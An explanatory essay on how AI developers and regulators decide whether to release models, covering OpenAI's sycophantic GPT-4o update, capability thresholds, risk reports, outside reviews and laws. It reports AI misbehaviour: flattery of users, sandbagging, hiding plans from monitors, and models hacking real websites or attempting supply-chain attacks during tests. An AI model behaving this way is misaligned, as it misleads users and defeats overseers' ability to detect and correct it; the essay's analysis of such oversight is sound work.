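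Waymo did restrict its service after two other faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that slowed for flooded lanes on faster roads but didn't stop. Waymo tightened its weather limits while it worked on a repair. It also restricted freeway driving because its cars could enter closed construction zones and keep driving at speed, according to an NHTSA recall document. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so a crash caused by that fault wouldn't have appeared in it.

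Favarò and colleagues agree that a company needs limits on particular behaviours as well as on total harm. But they publish no thresholds, so nobody outside Waymo can tell how many times its cars could illegally pass a school bus before the company would hold back a release.

### What carries over to language models

A developer of language models could copy much of Waymo's process. It could set a separate target for each kind of harm before testing, give the final decision to people who didn't run the tests, and decide at the same meeting how many users should get the new model. It should also retest specific behaviours after every update. When Waymo changed how its cars predicted traffic, it unintentionally changed how they obeyed a law. Retraining a chatbot to be more helpful could similarly make it worse at refusing dangerous requests.

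Waymo's measurements are harder to copy for a general-purpose chatbot. Waymo chooses the streets and weather in which its cars drive, while people can ask a chatbot about almost anything. Crashes leave visible damage, and Waymo has to report them, but someone who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot may never find out that it was bad. Most of what chatbots do also has no human baseline. Police have long recorded how often drivers crash, but nobody has comparable records of how often people get harmful advice from friends, doctors or search engines.

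The refund agent is more like a driverless car in these respects. The retailer can limit it to orders under $200, check a sample of its payments against the retailer's records to count the wrong ones, and compare its error rate with that of the staff.

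## How do developers of general-purpose models decide?

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented bad release of a general-purpose model, because the company published an account of the evidence it had and why it went ahead.

### The GPT-4o update

The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it favoured pleasing answers over honest ones. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The table shows the evidence OpenAI had before the launch, as described in its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

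| Evidence | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on checks | Conversations between the model and experienced staff | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions about suicide and health | No block on the launch |
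| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and its researchers were studying related problems. The hands-on testers didn't name the problem either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh good scores and happy users against the testers' vague unease, and decided to launch.

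Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that a review like this involves hundreds of signals, and argues that AI researchers instinctively trust what they can measure over gut feeling. But good scores for maths and coding, however many there are, provide little evidence about sycophancy. The A/B test may even have favoured sycophancy, because people often like agreeable answers. OpenAI had also started to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, so the A/B test partly measured what training had encouraged.

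Users' approval of an update can be a warning that it is sycophantic. Suppose, for illustration, that one update in ten is sycophantic. Testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of the others, while users approve of 90% of sycophantic updates and 60% of the others. The testers' unease raises the probability of sycophancy from 10% to 25%. If unease and approval are independent within each group of updates, the users' approval then raises it to 33%.

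OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day, so there was no time for a harm that develops slowly to appear in a small group of users first. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It had previously used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an extra trial phase with volunteer users for some launches.

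Testers' concerns shouldn't always override the metrics. Lambert points out that odd-seeming models are common, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have worried about an update that turned out to be fine. But their unease was a good reason to investigate further. For example, staff could have taken a few hundred conversations from consenting users in the A/B test and graded the model's advice. The test had real users, which many benchmarks lack, but it measured whether they approved of an answer, not whether it helped them. Deployment simulation would have had a similar weakness unless someone had thought to look for flattery or the automated audit had found it.

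### Thresholds for severe risks

Developers set capability thresholds for severe risks, such as an attack with a biological weapon. These thresholds are levels of dangerous ability at which developers have said they will require stronger safeguards. OpenAI could restore the old version of GPT-4o in a day, but restoring an earlier model would not undo such an attack.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

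OpenAI calls its highest threshold for cyberattacks "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily block a release. Anthropic released one model in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 is for general use, and its safeguards block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, along with some harmless requests. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to people and organisations it has vetted. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level, as Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI had first scaled up its tests of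 the safeguards and its own security controls.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold still takes a lot of judgement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an Anthropic biology test that gave people 16 hours to solve a difficult research problem with Claude Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

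Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each of these documents, agrees with that decision but objects that Anthropic hasn't stated what score would have changed it. This is a serious gap by the standard of the refund agent's release criterion. Anthropic has a claim and several measures, but without a threshold fixed beforehand, nobody outside the company can tell whether a feasibility score of 5 would have changed the decision.

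### When one failure is too many

Staged release relies on failures being mild enough to learn from. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, the developer can't wait for one to appear among the first 1% of users. If a bad release would do 10,000 times as much harm as a good one would do good, then under the earlier formula for release decisions, the developer would need to be more than 99.99% sure that the model was safe enough. Very few people ever attempt an attack that could kill thousands, so a few months without one after release would add little to that confidence, and most of the evidence has to come from before the release.

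For dangerous abilities, pass@k is a better measure than pass^k, because an attacker can keep trying and may need only one success. A model with a 5% chance of completing an attack on each attempt would fail ten test runs in a row about 60% of the time. An attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

A low score is reassuring only if the test drew out the model's full ability. A model might fail because its safety training made it refuse, because it lacked a tool that an attacker would have, or because it deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging. It might also have run out of time, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) plots results against the number of tokens, or units of text, the model was allowed to process. In one of its simulated attacks on a company network, AISI let several models use up to 100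 million tokens per run. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. A test with a much lower token limit could have missed those successes.

A test can also be too easy to show where a model's ability ends. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate cutting-edge research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on trends from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

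Harder tests can help show a model's limits. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on challenges at four levels of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges at the top level, Elite, which is some evidence of a limit. The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, though, since Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

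High scores are easier to interpret, because a model can't repeatedly complete an attack by accident. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the institute's hardest simulated company network, which had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the model succeeds at least 78% of the time under those conditions. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold.

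The conditions favoured the models because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI also switched off the safeguards. This was the right choice for measuring ability, but it means the result can't show how well those safeguards work in public use.

Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI couldn't rule out the Critical level based on its own early tests, so it prepared safeguards without waiting for proof of this kind. This is a sensible rule for severe risks because it protects the public while the evidence is uncertain. Tests also become outdated quickly. AISI spent five months building the network, and both Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them.

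### Safety cases and risk reports

When a developer can no longer show that a model is incapable of serious harm, it has to argue that the harm is unlikely for other reasons, which it can do in a safety case. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt at such a case for language models in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe was very low, but not fully negligible.

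Anthropic now publishes such reports regularly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models as of 15 July and runs to 186 pages. Its section on misalignment, which concerns models that act against their developers' intentions, rests on eight claims. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains the calculation behind them, which can be written as

risk = Σ *P*ᵢ*H*ᵢ*U*ᵢ.

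The sum covers three kinds of misalignment: known problems, unknown problems that affect a model's behaviour in many situations, and unknown problems that appear only in particular situations. For each kind, *P* is the probability that it exists, *H* is the expected harm if it does, and *U* is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Mowshowitz accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can estimate its terms well.

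The first of the eight claims is that the models probably can't do much harm covertly, for instance by planning it without revealing anything in their written reasoning. Several other claims depend on this one. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful plans and their misses are independent. Then 1 plan in 1,000 gets past all three. If there is also a 5% chance that the model can hide its plans from every safeguard, the probability that a plan gets through rises to about 5%. Anthropic lists as limitations the possibilities that its models have stronger covert abilities, or are more aware of being evaluated, than it believes.

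Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. Its September system card attributes the change to uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz describes 141,006 cases in which models mistakenly had open internet access, including three in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only during a large review of past tests that it began after similar events at OpenAI. The incidents caused no catastrophe, but they are strong evidence against assuming that Anthropic's monitoring would quickly detect a model doing something dangerous.

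For some of these risks, deciding at release is too late. The August report covers a model that is more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic uses internally but doesn't plan to release. Anthropic also thinks misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through its own use, where they may work on the code and training data of future models, than through customers' use. The report therefore describes a review before internal use begins.

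### What outside reviewers found

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

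The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, a more capable successor won't have that protection, and Anthropic may not be able to tell when it has gone.

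METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on a different risk in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Some of it came from a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It was persuaded by evidence that appeared after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including its own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating an important field. Some of the evidence that was needed before the release therefore came from the release itself. This did no harm in this case, but it would be dangerous to learn only after release that a model had crossed a threshold.

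By autumn, METR had much better access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that, to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Outsiders are better off with METR's judgement than with Anthropic's alone, but they can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

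Evaluators can have narrower access before a release. For its pre-release opinion on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) used the model through the kind of API available to the public and received some information from Anthropic, including answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research. The later assessment, which drew on much more internal information, estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Mowshowitz cites that estimate to argue that Anthropic should have treated its threshold for AI research as crossed.

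### What can block a release, and who decides

The three leading American developers have similar processes for handling severe risks. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case review before the external launch of a model that has reached a "critical capability level". The company's own governance bodies judge whether the case is good enough.

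Anthropic also makes its own release decisions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz notes that it didn't request one for the August report. METR's reviews inform these decisions but don't control them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended outside assessment to AI agents used inside Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic, though this too was a voluntary pilot.

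Ordinary reliability counts for less in these systems. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI made the clearest commitment to let unreliability block a launch, but it didn't say what failure rate would be enough to do so. Anthropic's analysis of misalignment leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code. Its September system card reports that the new model had mixed results on standard safety tests compared with Mythos 5, and Anthropic released it anyway. The retailer therefore can't assume that a model that passed these reviews will handle refunds correctly.

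Unreliability can count in favour of releasing a model. METR was less worried about Mythos 5 because the model probably couldn't complete long research projects reliably. An improvement that helps the retailer could also bring a model closer to a threshold for severe risk, so the developer has to assess usefulness and risk separately.

In 2026, the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance of safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, criticized this change. Calvin also objects to Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework", which he says has no binding rules on internal use. In August, Anthropic rewrote its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological weapons. Mowshowitz worries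 that the new biological threshold considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts, and could miss other ways it might help someone develop a weapon.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the changes to the policy as necessary for flexibility. He argues that a company can do more to raise the industry's standards if it stays among the leaders. He also points to costly decisions Anthropic has made for safety, such as delaying Mythos and applying strict biological safeguards. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far, and he accepts that a company that could never relax a rule would avoid writing strict ones.

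A developer can reasonably change a threshold that turns out to measure the wrong thing. But a company with a finished model and competitors close behind is badly placed to judge whether its own limit was too strict. It could reduce this conflict of interest by changing thresholds only between launches, publishing in advance which results would trigger each threshold, and asking an outside reviewer to approve any loosening. Laws that require developers to publish their frameworks make such changes easier to notice, although the published thresholds can still be vague.

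## What evidence do regulators ask for?

A developer can change its own thresholds but not the law. AI laws differ in what a company has to show, who judges the evidence, when they see it, and what happens if it falls short.

| Regime | What the company must show | To whom | When | If it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Safety and effectiveness for a stated medical use, or equivalence to a device already on sale | The regulator | Before sale | The company can't sell the device |
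| EU rules for high-risk AI | Suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Often only itself at first; for some products, an outside assessor | Before sale and throughout use | Fines or a recall |
| State laws on frontier AI | That it has a published safety framework and follows it | The public and the state, plus auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Mostly on publication and after incidents | Mainly fines |
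| US executive order of June 2026 | The model's ability to carry out cyberattacks | Security agencies | Before trusted partners get access | Nothing under the order itself |

### Approval before sale

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. For the riskiest devices, a company has to provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually with evidence from clinical trials. For most AI devices, companies use an easier route called 510(k) clearance, which requires them to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

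IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised through the De Novo route in 2018, shows that this process can come close to a proper release criterion. The device detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 people with diabetes in primary care practices. Before the trial, they set thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The device reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could still have been slightly below the threshold. The retailer's criterion for its refund agent is stricter on this point because it requires 95% confidence that the agent meets each limit.

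Clearance by comparison needs less evidence. If a company shows that its new scanner finds as many tumours as an older one, the FDA may clear it without a trial to test whether patients live longer. The older scanner may itself have reached the market by comparison with a third. Relying on comparison is reasonable for small improvements to a device that works, but a long chain of comparisons can end with a product that nobody has shown to help patients.

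Updates complicate approval because a company may want to retrain its software several times a year. In 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The FDA's December 2024 guidance describes three parts: the changes the company intends to make, the method it will use to develop and test them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of an eye scanner could get permission to retrain its software for a new camera, provided that sensitivity stays above a stated level on images kept out of training. If the retrained version passes, the company can release it without another application. The permission doesn't cover changes that fail the test or fall outside the plan.

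Such a plan settles what evidence a new version will need, before anyone has a finished version to defend. Developers of language models could voluntarily do the same, although they would find it harder to list in advance everything that retraining might change.

Evidence from devices in use is less developed. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused. These reports can reveal a device that burns someone, but they are poor at revealing software that misses slightly more tumours each year as hospitals change their equipment. In January 2025, draft FDA guidance recommended that companies plan how to monitor performance in use, and in September the FDA asked the public how best to measure it.

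The FDA's authority also depends on what a product is for. A chatbot that its developer doesn't market for diagnosis or treatment generally needs no authorisation, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. The chatbots in Bean and colleagues' study, which made volunteers no better at choosing what to do, were of this kind.

### Duties that depend on the risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates uses of AI according to how much harm they could do. Its high-risk category includes systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or serve as safety components in regulated products. Providers must test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined beforehand, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. Each system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, and its instructions for use must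 state its accuracy and how the provider measured it.

The Act doesn't set the thresholds. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider also checks its own compliance, while many medical devices need an assessment by an outside body. A careless provider could therefore choose a lenient threshold and pass its own test. But authorities can later demand the documents, order a recall and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

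Providers of high-risk systems must also collect and analyse data on performance in use. They normally have 15 days to report a serious incident after linking it to their system, and less if someone has died. Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards for meeting the Act's general requirements weren't ready.

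General-purpose models have separate rules, which have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the rules began. A developer can use the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that it complies. The code's safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Companies that sign up to it must define in advance the level of severe risk they would accept, and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model when they bring it to market. They also normally need an independent evaluation. As with high-risk systems, the company proposes the risk limit, but here a regulator can question it from the start.

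The refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category, so the retailer's main duty under the Act would be to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. The retailer would still decide, within the limits of consumer law, whether the agent is reliable enough to pay refunds.

### Disclosure and audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework or makes false statements about risk, but the law doesn't let officials approve or refuse a model.

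New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It covers companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

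A developer can comply with a disclosure law by publishing a weak framework and following it. Outsiders can compare companies' promises, but they have to rely on each company's own account of much of what happens inside it.

Illinois tries to address this problem with SB 315, signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, and their value will depend on how much access the auditors get and what they check. An auditor who checks only whether Anthropic followed its own policy could give the company a clean report without considering whether the policy's thresholds were too high. METR's reviewers did consider the quality of Anthropic's evidence, and criticised that more than anything else.

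Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. But annual audits would be too infrequent to decide most releases, because a developer may release several models between them. The auditor can judge the process that produced those models but usually can't stop a particular launch.

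### Voluntary access and a forced withdrawal

No US statute gives the government general power to approve AI models before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, sets up a voluntary arrangement instead. It requires agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

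CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* described this as a sign that the administration had little interest in regulation. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued that the order created the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the US. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Lawfare noted that this was the first time the US had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

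The government acted through a type of letter that tells one company it needs an export licence. Just Security calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented and points out that the government doesn't publish such letters. Outsiders therefore couldn't check the evidence or the standard officials applied. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that officials relied on findings from Amazon, and that one official described the controls as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the controls.

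About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain organisations use Mythos 5 again because he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", according to a letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the original order.

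OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The broad launch was approved on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

That article argues that these steps together amount to licensing and that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank, but free-market critics agree with it here. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the Anthropic directive the mandatory preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed, with even less process. The government's defenders can reply that OpenAI agreed to its request and that officials used an existing legal power against a specific danger. But a company that has just seen a competitor lose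 its best models for almost three weeks has a strong reason to agree, so in practice OpenAI's launch depended on the government's consent.

The lack of published criteria is a more serious fault than the use of government power. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two aren't independent.) A developer can't know which tests to run if it doesn't know what result the government wants, and the public can't tell whether two companies face the same standard. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises a similar argument by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who finds no coherent legal framework for when the government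 should use this power.

Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a test of hacking skills could help attackers and let developers train on the answers. The government could still publish who decides, how long a decision may take, what kinds of evidence count and how a company can appeal. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and recommends that Congress require disclosure and court review whenever this happens.

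### Measurement standards under construction

Companies and officials need agreed ways to measure whatever a law requires. In the US, NIST develops most of these methods, and its guidance is voluntary.

NIST's AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run tests, and analyze and report results. NIST published it as a draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, but had not published a final version by early December. AI 800-3, which covers the statistics of benchmark scores, is a finished report.

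In a comment on NIST's draft, Princeton University researchers ask the agency to make reliability a separate evaluation objective. The draft focuses on what models can do, and treats the number of times to run each task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They also want evaluators to measure robustness and confidence, as they did in their own study, and to report the worst outcomes as well as the average. Published transcripts would let others check for rule violations that the final score doesn't show.

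Running each task five times costs about five times as much as running it once, which would be difficult for organisations with little money or time. A sensible compromise would be to require repeated runs when an agent will act without supervision and make them optional otherwise. NIST could also adopt this advice without adopting Princeton's overall reliability score, which partly counts accuracy a second time.

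The researchers suggest that reliability thresholds should inform deployment decisions, as they do for aircraft. They also recommend an incident reporting system like aviation's, where crews can describe mistakes anonymously. Such a system would help the retailer learn from the mistakes of other companies' refund agents before its own agent repeated them.

Reliability tests can also miss discrimination, because an agent can consistently treat one group worse than another. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 10% of requests from a group that makes up a tenth of customers, and 1% of everyone else's. Its overall rate is 1.9%, just within the retailer's limit of 2%. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other groups ask NIST to recommend tests for discrimination and separate results for each protected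 group. They also want stricter standards in fields such as housing, lending and healthcare, including mandatory monitoring after deployment.

The alliance had tested whether language models steered homebuyers by race when recommending houses. Staff who checked the raw data by hand found invented facts and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed. The alliance also warns that a supplier may retire the model an evaluator uses as a judge, which would prevent any long-term comparison. In its letter, the alliance asks NIST to recommend what an organisation should do when an evaluation finds harm. This would be useful, since a test changes little if nobody has decided how to respond to a bad result.

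NIST has also started to run tests itself through its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, where developers submit models for testing on hidden data, so the models can't have trained on the answers. The programme began in July 2026 with tasks on quantum devices, genomics and video, and is due to grow over four phases. Data owners can contribute their own tasks and have NIST test leading models on them, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. NIST publishes the results but warns that they may not carry over to new tasks and aren't an endorsement. This blind test would be a good template for the government's classified benchmark, because it keeps the data secret while making the rules and results public.

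NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft that is closer to what the retailer needs. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft, AI 200-2, sets out a four-stage method in which an organisation starts from its own objectives and builds an assessment from several tests, called events. The retailer could replay old requests, run a trial with customers and have staff try to trick the agent. NIST published the draft in August and took comments until 6 October.

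The newest draft concerns "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using AI. NIST announced it on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI means "super intelligence", with comments open until 22 February. Standard methods for measuring uplift would help with decisions about severe risks, since Anthropic's biology thresholds depend on how much a model helps people. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten practices for when an AI agent in training or testing takes significant actions nobody told it to take. One is to notify the government, which is also voluntary.

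Countries are also trying to agree on methods. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU, completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. That document, NAAIMES (2026), doesn't cover how to interpret results. For the reliability of agents, it refers readers to other work, including NIST's draft AI 800-2. Princeton's researchers want that draft changed because it doesn't treat reliability as a separate objective. Neither document yet gives officials an agreed way to decide whether an agent is reliable enough.

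### Who should have to prove what?

Tests often don't show whether a system is safe enough, so the law has to specify what happens when regulators can't tell. If developers have the burden of proof, all of these uncertain models stay off the market, including the good ones, whereas if regulators have it, the bad ones are sold too. Under the earlier formula for release decisions, if 90% of these models are good enough, blocking them all is better only if a bad release does more than nine times as much harm as a good one does good. This is a reason to put the burden on developers for systems that could help someone build a biological weapon, and on regulators for systems that suggest recipes.

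Medicine is the usual model for putting the burden of proof on developers. Since 1962, US drug companies have had to show in well-controlled studies that a new drug works. The strongest reason to copy this for AI is that companies will pay for good studies if they can't sell without evidence. If they can sell until someone proves harm, they may be better off not looking for it. Approval also happens before anyone is hurt, which matters most for irreversible harms.

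But a drug has a fixed formula, a dose and a disease to treat, while a general-purpose model has none of these. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue that simple approval rules fit frontier AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define, its harms are deeply uncertain, and many companies are involved in building and using one model. A trial of IDx-DR could measure how often it missed one disease, but no trial of similar size could cover everything people ask ChatGPT. Harms as rare as a successful biological attack wouldn't appear in a trial at all.

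Delay is another drawback. A 90-day review would take up about a quarter of the life of a model that its developer replaces after a year. Change plans like those for medical devices could shorten later reviews, but only for changes the developer had foreseen.

Critics also fear that officials would misuse the power to refuse a release. The commentary *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* criticises the June controls for treating AI like a weapon and centralising control over it. The episode shows how much damage an arbitrary decision can do, but it is weaker evidence against approval by statute, because a statute could require published criteria, deadlines and appeals, all of which were missing in June. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, makes the related objection that the executive order relies on broad discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. A general approval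 regime would probably need a new act of Congress in any case.

Requiring approval therefore seems most defensible for narrow uses with measurable outcomes, such as diagnosis, and for a few severe dangers. For those dangers, regulators would have to judge capability tests and safeguards, because they couldn't wait for outcomes.

Some researchers think the argument about the burden of proof should start with how to get better evidence. Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should produce more evidence. They recommend incentives for testing before release, more disclosure of companies' safety practices, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for independent researchers who look for faults.

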